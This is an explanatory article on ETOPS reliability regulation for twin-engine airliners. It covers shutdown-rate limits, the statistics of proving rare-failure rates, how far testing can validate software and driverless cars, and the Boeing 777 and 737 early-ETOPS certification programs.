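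EASA does much the same. Its engineers estimate how much each fix should improve reliability, then use the predicted shutdown rate to decide the longest diversion time for which the airframe-engine combination qualifies. Any fix the manufacturer counts toward that prediction becomes part of the approved design.

By April 1989, regulators had granted the first approvals for 180 minutes, to the 767-300ER with a newer General Electric engine and to American Airlines as its operator. American's engine shutdown rate on its older 767-200s was 0.019, just inside the new limit, according to December 1989 figures cited by DeSantis. The airline had had no shutdowns on its 767-300s.

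The European regulator, EASA, asks for a shorter record, normally 100,000 engine-hours for a new engine and 50,000 for a derivative (an engine closely related to one that already flies on an ETOPS aircraft). Both also need 12 months of service. EASA's reason is that modern engines have reached a stable level of reliability by then. The table shows what these figures mean for twins that fly ten hours a day.

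| Engine-hours | Requirement | Aircraft needed to reach it in a year | Shutdowns expected at a rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | US | 35 | 5 |
| 100,000 | Europe, new engine | 14 | 2 |
| 50,000 | Europe, derivative engine | 7 | 1 |

With so few expected shutdowns, luck strongly affects the result, especially in the last row. EASA can justify the smaller figure for a derivative engine only because it also relies on what it knows about the parent engine, and it adjusts the requirement according to how much the two have in common.

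Total hours can also mislead because they don't show how long each engine has run. A fleet of 100 new engines reaches 100,000 hours when each has run for 1,000, but EASA considers that an individual engine must run for 3,000 to 4,000 hours before its problem areas appear. EASA therefore looks at the engines with the most hours as well as the total.

For diversions longer than 180 minutes, the FAA set the limit on the engine shutdown rate at 0.01. European regulators preferred a sliding scale that reaches 0.01 only for ten-hour diversions, and criticized the American limit for not varying with the length of the diversion. The FAA replied that it intended this, so that once an engine meets 0.01, the agency does not have to reassess it each time a manufacturer asks for a longer diversion limit. The equipment that runs out soonest, such as the gas that suppresses a cargo fire, then determines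 how far the aircraft can go.

The Europeans also wanted 0.01 for flights using the 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific. The FAA kept 0.02 because it regarded these flights as 180-minute operations that go farther only when the usual airports are unavailable.

### One shutdown in a small fleet

The FAA compares two fleets to show the problem with an airline's own shutdown rate. A fleet of 100 twins, each flying an average of ten hours a day, accumulates 730,000 engine-hours in a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01. A fleet of ten twins flying the same daily hours accumulates 73,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown puts its rate at 0.014. The rate then stays above 0.01 for a full year, until the shutdown drops out of the average.

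The smaller airline's shutdown rate for a year can be zero, 0.014, 0.027 and so on, but never 0.01. Even if its engines were exactly as reliable as the limit requires, it would have about an even chance of at least one shutdown in any given year, and a single shutdown would put it over the limit.

The same thing can happen to a whole world fleet when the aircraft is new. DeSantis reports that the Airbus A320 with CFM56-5 engines had a rate of 0.14 after four months of service, seven times the limit for 180 minutes. A single shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours produces that figure. The engine had only two shutdowns in its first two years, but by this measure it took 16 months to become reliable. Its rate had fallen below 0.02 by the time the first shutdown dropped out of the average.

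Airlines and manufacturers feared that regulators would withdraw approvals over events like these. The FAA said many comments on its 2003 proposal were attempts to have fewer events counted or to soften the consequences of a high shutdown rate. It replied that it would not revoke an airline's approval because of its shutdown rate alone.

The FAA's response to engine shutdowns depends on their cause. The airline must investigate every shutdown and tell the FAA what it is doing to prevent another. If its shutdown rate passes a threshold set slightly above the world-fleet limit, it must also look for a common cause or a systemic error across its operation. The FAA considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest that the airline's fixes are inadequate, and it accepts that a small fleet may need up to a year to get back under the limit even with adequate fixes. But if the shutdowns share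 a cause within the airline's own ETOPS program, the FAA may shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its ETOPS approval until it has corrected the problem. When the engine's design is at fault, punishing one airline makes less sense because others fly the same engine.

Manufacturers are responsible for keeping the world fleet's shutdown rate within the limit. They must send airlines the instructions needed to do this, and the FAA can make fixes compulsory with an airworthiness directive. General Electric objected to this part of the proposal, citing an FAA policy under which fewer than 2 shutdowns per 10,000 flights of an engine is not an unsafe condition. That threshold equals 0.025 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours on eight-hour flights and 0.1 on two-hour flights, so an engine could exceed the shutdown limit for 180-minute ETOPS and still be acceptable under the general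 policy. The FAA replied that the policy was only advisory. It withdrew the disputed paragraph as unnecessary because it could already treat a high shutdown rate as unsafe, even when no single cause was unsafe by itself.

EASA notes that a single event may call for corrective action even when the fleet is meeting its target shutdown rate. A dangerous design flaw that has so far stopped one engine in a fleet of thousands hardly changes that rate.

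Regulators watch less closely as an engine's service record grows. EASA may declare a family of engines mature after 500,000 hours, if each approved model has stayed within its target for two years and the family has flown in a wide range of conditions. The board that tracks the family's reliability then stops its regular meetings, and the manufacturer sends basic statistics once a year unless something goes wrong. A new model or a significant design change must qualify separately. The American rules have a similar test for twins approved before they have a service record. According to CustomsMobile, the manufacturer must track and report problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours, and then until the shutdown rate meets the limit and the FAA judges it stable.

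### Why shutdown rates fell

Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 it put the actual rate at 0.01 or lower. Both major Canadian carriers were already below 0.01 in 1992 figures that DeSantis cites, and one had a rate of 0.006 on its 767-300ERs. The aircraft type in Heinzerling's data had a rate of 0.004 between 2005 and 2008. In 2025, Fortunato still gave about 0.01 as typical, but that is a round figure for jets in general, so we can't tell from it whether rates have kept falling.

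The FAA's 2008 circular describes the improvement in twins as "due in large measure" to the requirements of the first two ETOPS circulars. The agency wrote those requirements, so it is not a neutral judge, but its explanation is plausible. A limit on the world-fleet shutdown rate gives manufacturers a reason to find the cause of each shutdown, and the fix can then go to every aircraft with that engine. Pratt & Whitney, for example, urged airlines to inspect engines for frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts, all of which had caused shutdowns on ETOPS aircraft.

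The best evidence for the effect of maintenance comes from United Airlines, which applied ETOPS practices to its four-engine 747s even though they were exempt. Tom Edwards Jr. of United reported at a 1991 symposium that this had greatly reduced in-flight engine shutdowns on those aircraft. DeSantis gives no figures for the reduction, and the airline was reporting on its own work, but the gain did not depend on designing a new engine for ETOPS.

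Airlines also had a strong financial incentive to prevent shutdowns, with or without a regulator. At an industry seminar around that time, airlines estimated that a shutdown cost $850,000 on average, and a third of them put it above $1 million. An industry study estimated the average yearly profit from an aircraft at about $639,000, so one shutdown could cost more than a year's profit from the aircraft. Jet engines had also been improving since the 1950s, long before ETOPS existed.

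Longer flights, rather than better engines, may explain part of the fall. ETOPS moved twins from shorter routes to ocean crossings, where they spend more of each flight in cruise. On Heinzerling's figures, going from three-hour to eight-hour flights would by itself cut the measured rate by about 40%, compared with the total fall of 50%, from 0.02 to 0.01. Many twins stayed on short flights, so the real effect must have been smaller.

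Aircraft with three and four engines could serve as a comparison group, because they were exempt from ETOPS until 2007. The FAA reports that their shutdown rates also improved. It sees this as a benefit of better designs and maintenance that spread from the twins, and United's 747s fit that account. But the same pattern would appear if all engines had been getting better for unrelated reasons, and the FAA writes only that ETOPS requirements "appear to have had some impact" on these engines. ETOPS probably did speed up the repair of known faults, but the published rates don't show how much of the improvement it caused.

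## What a limited record can prove about rare failures

An engine that exactly meets the 180-minute limit of 0.02 should shut down about five times in the 250,000 engine-hours that US rules normally require. By luck alone, one fleet with such engines may have two shutdowns and another eight. The Poisson distribution describes this scatter. It applies to events that are rare, happen independently of one another and have a constant average rate. If the expected number of events is m, the probability of exactly k events is

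P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

Suppose a regulator accepted any engine with five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. The table shows how often engines of different quality would pass.

| True rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected shutdowns | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 96% |
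| 0.02 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.03 | 7.5 | 24% |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 1.5% |

The test catches an engine at 0.05, but it passes about a quarter of engines at 0.03 and rejects more than a third of engines exactly at the limit.

The same formula gives the range of true rates that fit a record of five shutdowns. The usual 95% interval excludes rates so low that five or more shutdowns would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and rates so high that five or fewer would have had less than a 2.5% chance. The interval runs from about 0.0065 to 0.047. An engine at the bottom of that range is reliable enough for diversions beyond 180 minutes, while one at the top barely qualifies for 120.

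The risk of losing both engines depends on the square of the shutdown rate, so the sevenfold range in the rate becomes about a fiftyfold range in the risk. For an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, EASA's formula gives 1.5 double failures per billion flight hours at a rate of 0.02. At the two ends of the interval, it gives 0.16 and 8.2. The European target of 3 lies between them, so a record of five shutdowns in 250,000 hours can't show whether the aircraft meets it.

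More data narrow the interval slowly, because halving its relative width takes about four times as many events. Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 shutdowns, or 5 million engine-hours at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, and more reliable engines need longer records. Heinzerling's 62 shutdowns in 15.4 million engine-hours put the true rate between about 0.003 and 0.005. Even these intervals are too narrow if shutdowns come in clusters, for example because many engines received parts from the same faulty batch.

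### A record with no failures

A fleet with no shutdowns has a measured rate of zero, but that doesn't prove its engines never fail. With k = 0, the Poisson formula gives the probability of a clean record as e^(−m), where m is the true rate multiplied by the number of engine-hours. That probability is about 5% when m is 3. So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of engine-hours, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean record of 250,000 engine-hours shows only that the rate is probably below 0.012 per 1,000 engine-hours.

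A fleet would need to fly three billion hours without a particular failure to show directly that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. That would take about 1,000 years at the 2004 level of ETOPS traffic, about 2.9 million flight hours a year. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

ETOPS regulators reached figures this small by multiplying the chance of one engine failing by the chance of the other failing. Both chances are calculated from the engine shutdown rate, which can be estimated from a few million engine-hours without observing a double failure. But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent.

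Checking from the record that engine failures are independent would take almost as long as the direct test. For a three-hour diversion with engines that shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, shared causes are a minor part of the risk only if they account for far fewer than 1 in 17,000 shutdowns. By the rule of three, regulators would need about 50,000 shutdowns without a double failure, or 2.5 billion engine-hours, just to show that the share is below 1 in 17,000. The case for independence has to come mostly from other evidence, such as the aircraft's design, the way mechanics work on it and investigations of individual incidents.

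### Software and the limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and other dangerous systems. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Its failures can still follow the same statistics, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

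The requirement itself isn't excessive. At one failure per billion hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Their objection is that nobody can show by testing that a system meets it. They start from a form of complete ignorance about the failure rate and suppose that a program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

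t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. It would need a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of running a billion more.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Butler and Finelli extended the trend of improvement in six test programs until it reached the required reliability. Even if the trend held, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

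Engineers also tried multiplying failure rates for software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. For a program that runs once a second, the chance of such a failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

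A long test may not expose the error. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, there would be about 3 joint failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million hours, about 300 times higher, a 100-year test would have more than a 90% chance of showing no joint failures.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Suppose two versions each fail on 7 inputs in 10,000, the average in the experiment. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 1 input in 2 million. If all the failures fell among the hardest 1% of inputs, both would fail on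 about 1 in 20,000, even if the programmers had never spoken to each other.

Critics can fairly object that such experiments used relatively unreliable programs. But nobody can observe enough joint failures between very reliable programs to confirm that those fail independently either. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in computers with separate housings and power supplies, though they consider it unprovable even there. They reject it for design faults. By that reasoning, multiplying failure rates is sound for worn bearings in two engines, but not for a design mistake that both engines share.

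Western aviation authorities ask software developers to follow and document demanding practices, rather than prove statistically that their software meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that a particular program is reliable enough. British nuclear regulators instead lowered the reliability they required of the software. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the Sizewell B reactor's computerized protection system was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 times it was needed. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 because the plant had a simpler hardware system as a backup, and later tests supported that figure. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 with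 99% confidence requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, which is feasible.

Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the main doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test can recognize a wrong answer. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the other evidence.

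### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Bayesian inference combines a test record with other evidence, such as evidence from the design, checks on the code or experience with similar products. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The test record then shifts probability toward the rates that make that record more likely.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% confident that a rate is below some figure, but not for dividing the remaining 10% among higher rates in any particular way. Analysts often choose a distribution that makes the mathematics easy. When a test has produced few failures or none, the result can depend heavily on that choice.

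Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. It then uses the least favorable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. In an example from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a safety system's probability of failing when needed is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the worst case is a 99% chance that this probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the system always fails. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.0105, almost all of it from the 1% of doubt.

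Fifty successful tests rule out a system that always fails. In the worst case, the expert's doubt now falls on a system that fails about 2% of the time, which is often enough to matter but still leaves more than one chance in three of passing all 50 tests. The overall chance of failure drops to 0.00057. More successful tests bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the expert has given no reason to expect anything better. If the expert also gives a 90% chance that the system has no faults, 1,000 successful tests bring the figure down to 0.00003.

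Strong prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares how far driverless cars must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. Starting with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people reduces this to 69 million, while starting with only 10% raises it to 476 million. In the first case, the driving only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the assurance depends on the grounds for the initial 90%.

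Those grounds can be wrong even after an expensive assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Even a small chance that the grounds are wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

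Safe flights can soon rule out a very dangerous aircraft model, since it would almost certainly crash within 1,000 flights. A moderately dangerous model is harder to detect. Suppose a model is certified at a crash risk of 1 in 10 million per flight, but there is a 10% chance that its true risk is 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 safe flights, that 10% chance would be almost unchanged, and the average risk across both possibilities would still be about 1 in a million, ten times the certified figure.

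A limited record is a reason to expand gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, replace a claim about the long-run accident rate with a more modest one, such as a 90% chance that a fleet gets through the next year without an accident. A small fleet operates first, and its safe record justifies a longer or larger next stage. A growing fleet uses up the permitted amount of operation in fewer months, so the method also limits how fast the fleet can expand.

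ETOPS also expanded in stages, but extending the limit from 120 to 180 minutes allowed a plane to fly on one engine for another hour, which the earlier flights had not tested.

### When the system or its use changes

A failure rate describes a system in a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers had no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The prediction is easier for engines, because engineers know some of what stresses them. Even so, the same engine has a lower shutdown rate on long flights than on short ones. EASA asks manufacturers to reassess any change to an ETOPS aircraft or engine to see whether its design criteria apply.

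Discarding the whole record after every change would waste evidence, but keeping all of it assumes that the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving a new version of a driverless car needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original car did, because the assessor had strong evidence about the original car's own design but has only a comparison with the old version to support the new one.

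A very long clean record for the old car can make the comparison less useful, because it suggests that the old car is exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. In the least favorable case, the old car is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. More safe driving by the old car is very consistent with that case, so it eventually increases the number of miles the new car must drive.

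*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can use a thousand failure-free winter driving scenarios to replace only about 120 summer ones. This is a favorable case, since the car stays the same and the conditions probably get easier. The paper leaves software updates for later work.

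Engineers have traditionally kept changes to a product small and let each new version build its own record. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this, but warn that it works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. For example, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to a weaker part. Some large programs eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

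How useful an old record remains also depends on what it contains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. The paper finds that if the record counts failures without separating the two kinds, even cautious use of it can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. A bare count of engine shutdowns has a similar weakness because it doesn't distinguish a shutdown caused by a false warning from one caused by a broken bearing.

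## Tests in place of a service record: the Boeing 777

The FAA's 1988 scheme required a new twin-engine plane to build up a service record before it could fly 180 minutes from an airport. Boeing asked the FAA to approve its new 777 for that limit from the day airlines received it, when it would have no service record.

### Why Boeing wanted approval at delivery

The 777 was a large long-range twin. Its competitors, the three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the four-engine Airbus A340, could cross the Pacific as soon as an airline took delivery, because the 60-minute rule didn't apply to them. By DeSantis's account, a 777 would have been largely limited to domestic routes at first, and the airline would have had to wait two years for the 180-minute limit. Pratt & Whitney had already lost an engine order from Qantas because its engine didn't have enough hours for ETOPS, while a General Electric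 engine did.

Boeing began studying alternatives to a service record in 1988. Until then, manufacturers had fixed engine faults as airlines found them in service. For the 777, Boeing set a target shutdown rate in advance and divided it among the engine's components, much as EASA divides its acceptable accident rate among causes.

The FAA had reason to be wary. It had considered two earlier proposals from engine makers for approval without a service record, and neither engine met expectations, although one had a very low shutdown rate at first.

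### What the FAA required

The FAA can write special conditions for an aircraft when its general rules don't cover some feature of the design. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the 777, published in June 1994, combined five elements, and the agency considered no single element sufficient alone.

The most basic change was that Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent engine shutdowns. Ordinary rules required an aircraft to remain safe after a shutdown but did not require designers to make shutdowns rare. Boeing also had to review the problems that had caused shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft, and where possible on other manufacturers' aircraft, and show how the new design avoided each problem.

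Tests then had to show that these remedies worked and expose new faults. For each of the three engine makes, one engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and one aircraft had to make 1,000 real flights. For at least half of the real flights, the aircraft had to carry an engine that had already been through the ground test or a similar amount of use. Mechanics had to follow the published manuals throughout, so that the flights would also test the maintenance instructions.

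An FAA board compared the failures during testing with those on twins already approved for 180 minutes. If a serious problem needed a major redesign, the board could delay approval or recommend a shorter diversion time.

The last element continued after delivery. Boeing had to report and fix problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. During that time it also had to keep one test engine of each make at a higher cycle count than the most heavily used engine in any airline's fleet, so that faults linked to use would appear on the ground first.

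One commenter on the draft objected that no test program could demonstrate ETOPS reliability statistically. The FAA agreed, so it set no shutdown rate for the 777 to meet during testing. But it argued that early unreliability comes mostly from basic design or manufacturing mistakes, which thorough testing can find, and rarely from random failures. Aircraft with few design problems during certification had also generally been the most reliable in service.

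Another objection was that past problems teach little about new technology. The FAA replied that general lessons, such as those about quality control, still apply, and that Boeing would have to test any technology that was new to the company. The objection looked stronger in January 2013, when two serious lithium-ion battery failures led the FAA to ground the Boeing 787, which Boeing had also designed for ETOPS from the start.

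### The engine test

The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that had shut down engines on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many flights. But those problems had appeared somewhere in a whole fleet, while the test uses a single engine. If a fault stops one engine in 50 during its first 3,000 flights, a test of one engine under normal conditions has only a 2% chance of revealing it. With five-hour flights, 15 such faults would together cause 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the maximum rate allowed for 180-minute ETOPS.

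The test therefore has to be harsher than normal service. The FAA later added it to its general regulations, and the agency's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) Eligibility for Turbine Engines* (2010) explains how to run it. Each cycle runs the engine from start through taxi, takeoff, climb, cruise, descent and landing to a full stop. For about a third of the cycles the engine also supplies hot air for ice protection, and at least 50 starts must come after the engine has been off for three hours or more.

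A jet engine has two or three main rotors that turn at different speeds, and engineers unbalance each of them for the test. The low-speed and high-speed rotors have to vibrate at more than 90% of the manufacturer's recommended limit for engines in service. A middle rotor, if there is one, has to vibrate at more than 90% of the limit for a newly built engine.

Vibration drifts as the engine wears, so engineers measure it at least every 500 cycles and combine the results into one equivalent level:

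A = [Σ(Cᵢ × Aᵢ^5.68) / C]^(1/5.68)

Aᵢ is the average vibration during one stretch of the test, Cᵢ is the number of cycles in that stretch, and C is the target number of cycles, normally 3,000. The exponent comes from industry experience of how damage builds up in metal parts. It gives strong vibration most of the weight, so a cycle at 80% of the limit counts for only 28% as much damage as one at the full limit. If the equivalent level is between 85% and 90% of the limit, the manufacturer can run extra cycles or lower the limit for engines in service to the level it demonstrated.

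Three times during the test, the engine simulates a diversion. It runs at maximum continuous thrust for the longest diversion time the manufacturer wants approved, then at lower power for 15 minutes as if waiting to land, then for a minute as if the crew had abandoned a landing and climbed away. The last run must come within the final 100 cycles, when the engine is most worn. For 180-minute approval, the three runs total nine hours at maximum continuous thrust. They show that a worn engine can sustain a diversion, but nine hours is far too short to measure how often such an engine would fail.

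Afterward, the manufacturer takes the engine completely apart. It must track and resolve every potential cause of a shutdown that it finds, under *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the FAA's appendix of aircraft requirements.

### The 777's test flights

By 1995, according to DeSantis, the 777 program had flown more than 1,600 flights and 3,000 hours, about twice as much as the programs for the 757 and 767. Eight of the flights included a 180-minute diversion on one engine, for a total of 24 hours, as much diversion time as the 767 had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. The extra work added nine months to certification, and FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the aircraft, about three times as many as on any other.

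United Airlines, the first customer, flew 90 of the 1,000 flights as a simulated airline operation, Norris reported in Flight International. The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version for 180-minute ETOPS on May 30, 1995, and United began passenger service in June. The General Electric and Rolls-Royce versions received approval in October 1996.

Even this program was far too small to show that the engines met the limit. Its 3,000 flight hours amount to 6,000 engine-hours. If no engine had shut down in that time, the rule of three would have shown only that the shutdown rate was probably below 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 25 times the limit.

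The program was more useful for finding faults. In a Federal Register notice (2003), the FAA reviewed the tests of all three engine makes. Ground and flight tests before the 1,000-flight trials had exposed several engine design problems, and the FAA's board recommended approval only with fixes for them. The trials produced no major engine failure. Boeing reported nine problems from the portions of the trials flown with heavily used engines, but traced them to variations in manufacturing and assembly, not the engines' age.

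The FAA wanted many takeoffs and climbs because most engine shutdowns happen then, so only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. This left less chance of finding faults that develop only over hours in the cold at high altitude, such as trapped water freezing.

### Europe starts at 120 minutes

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which coordinated Europe's national regulators before EASA, would at first approve the 777 for no more than 120 minutes. DeSantis reports that the JAA wanted 20,000 hours of service before allowing 180 minutes with the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, which were derived from earlier models, and 50,000 hours with General Electric's GE90, which was new.

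An unnamed commenter on the FAA's draft had proposed the same steps. The FAA understood this commenter to be weighing the benefits of analysis and testing against their limitations. Another commenter argued that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes from the start, and that only designs closely related to earlier ones had been. This would explain why a new engine should wait longer.

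The FAA pointed to the Airbus A320, whose high early shutdown rate came from a single event in a small fleet. It also rejected the distinction between new and derived engines, because the industry had never agreed on how to define it and every jet engine is based partly on earlier ones.

The European thresholds were too low to verify a shutdown rate, since an engine at the 0.02 limit would average at most one shutdown before reaching them. The waiting period could reveal only faults that were common or appeared early, but it also kept the aircraft closer to airports while operators learned about it.

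At first, the two policies differed less in practice than on paper. United voluntarily stayed within 120 minutes for a few months to reassure its pilots' union, and Norris reported that British Airways no longer planned to begin its 777 service on ETOPS routes.

### The first years in service

No make of 777 engine had an in-flight shutdown during its first year with airlines. The table shows the highest 12-month shutdown rate each make reached after that, and the engine problems the FAA listed between October 1995 and November 1998.

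| Engine maker | Peak rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Month of peak | Problems listed | In-flight shutdowns among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney | 0.018 | October 1996 | 7 | 2 |
| General Electric | 0.021 | July 1998 | 8 | 5 |
| Rolls-Royce | 0.016 | December 1997 | 9 | 1 |

The FAA described these rates as within the limit of 0.02, although General Electric's slightly exceeded it for one month, after three shutdowns in 30 days. The rates are based on few shutdowns. Pratt & Whitney's peak reflects two in about 110,000 engine-hours, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.065.

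That fleet must also have passed 20,000 engine-hours well before its first engine shutdown, in August 1996. The European waiting period would therefore have ended before the shutdown it might have been expected to reveal, although one 777 had already diverted because of low oil.

The FAA worried more about the design problems than about the rates. Many of the other 16 events could have led to shutdowns in different circumstances. In one case, people investigating an oil leak on a Rolls-Royce engine happened to find a cracked weld that was leaking fuel.

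At least four of the eight shutdowns involved mistakes in maintenance or installation. Mechanics upgrading a Pratt & Whitney engine left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, for example, and the FAA lists a shutdown six weeks later as a repeat of the same problem. On a General Electric engine, someone had overtightened the bolts on an oil filter cover. Boeing had tested its maintenance procedures, but a trial with a few mechanics and aircraft can't include every mistake people will make across many airlines, or later upgrades.

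Other faults had been visible before delivery. When the engine makers took apart the engines from the 3,000-cycle tests, they noted wear or damage in parts that later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. They classed these findings as minor deviations from normal, and nobody was required to investigate how they might develop. The FAA concluded in 2003 that a more thorough inspection could have caught most of the early engine faults. Such faults are easier to recognize in hindsight, because engineers examining a worn engine have to judge which of many small marks matter.

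The FAA therefore required complete disassembly and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also replaced the 1,000 flights with fewer, longer ones, including diversions and flights into high-altitude cold after exposure to humid weather. The purpose of the flights changed from demonstrating reliability to showing that the aircraft could do what ETOPS required.

United Flight 842 had shown the same capability with passengers on board in March 2003, nearly eight years after the 777 entered service, when it flew for 177 minutes on one engine. That was close to the length of the diversions Boeing had rehearsed, and the remaining engine and backup systems worked as they had in the tests. But the flight is weak evidence about the risk of a second engine failure, because even an engine that only just met the reliability limit would almost always run that long.

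### The 737 that passed its tests

Boeing's next attempt at a shortcut, for a new generation of its smaller 737, went less well. Boeing repeated much of the 777 program, including the 3,000-cycle engine test with unbalanced rotors and three long diversions. The FAA agreed to accept 15,000 engine-hours of airline service in place of the 1,000 flights, partly because the engine was derived from a very reliable one.

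The tests revealed no significant engine design problem. The aircraft entered service in December 1997 and reached 15,000 engine-hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. On May 9, while the FAA was still assessing the aircraft, the first engine shut down, after about 30,000 engine-hours. Five more shut down by the end of July, and the six shutdowns had three underlying causes. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, well above even the 0.05 limit for 120 minutes.

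Airlines were receiving the 737 so quickly that new engine shutdowns occurred before Boeing and the engine maker could fix the known faults. The shutdown rate later fell as the growing fleet added hours without further shutdowns. The FAA approved the aircraft for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours and had a shutdown rate of 0.020.

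The FAA concluded from this, in the Federal Register, that serious failures during testing suggest a design isn't ready, but that their absence doesn't assure that it is. The agency doubted that 1,000 test flights would have found faults that had stayed hidden for 30,000 engine-hours. It still defended early approval, because the reporting system identified the causes quickly enough for the FAA to order fixes or withdraw permission. That defense depends on faults appearing in one engine at a time, and on regulators acting before a second engine fails on the same flight. The same defense remained important for later engines, including the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, whose flaws emerged only in service.

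An aircraft closely related to an approved one can rely on much of the same evidence. The FAA accepted the original 777 tests for later, more powerful versions of the same engines, along with smaller tests of the changes. In May 1998, Boeing (1998) announced that the longer 777-300 had received its basic certification and its 180-minute approval on the same day, a first for any manufacturer.

Since 2007, US regulations have let manufacturers of twins get design approval in three ways: with a service record, with the early ETOPS tests, or with a combination of the two. For the combination, the FAA requires at least 15,000 engine-hours in service and most of the early ETOPS program, but not its demonstration flights. This closely resembles the arrangement for the 737, which had the same hours requirement. An engine with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the 737's peak,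 would have about a 28% chance of completing those 15,000 hours without a shutdown.

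## Checking the airline as well as the aircraft

The FAA's 180-minute approval of the 777 covered only the design. Each airline that wanted to fly the aircraft that far from an airport still needed its own operational approval. Some of the 777's early engine shutdowns came from maintenance mistakes, which depend on who looks after the engine. After an engine fails, the passengers' safety also depends on how much fuel the airline loaded and whether its dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, chose an airport that is open.

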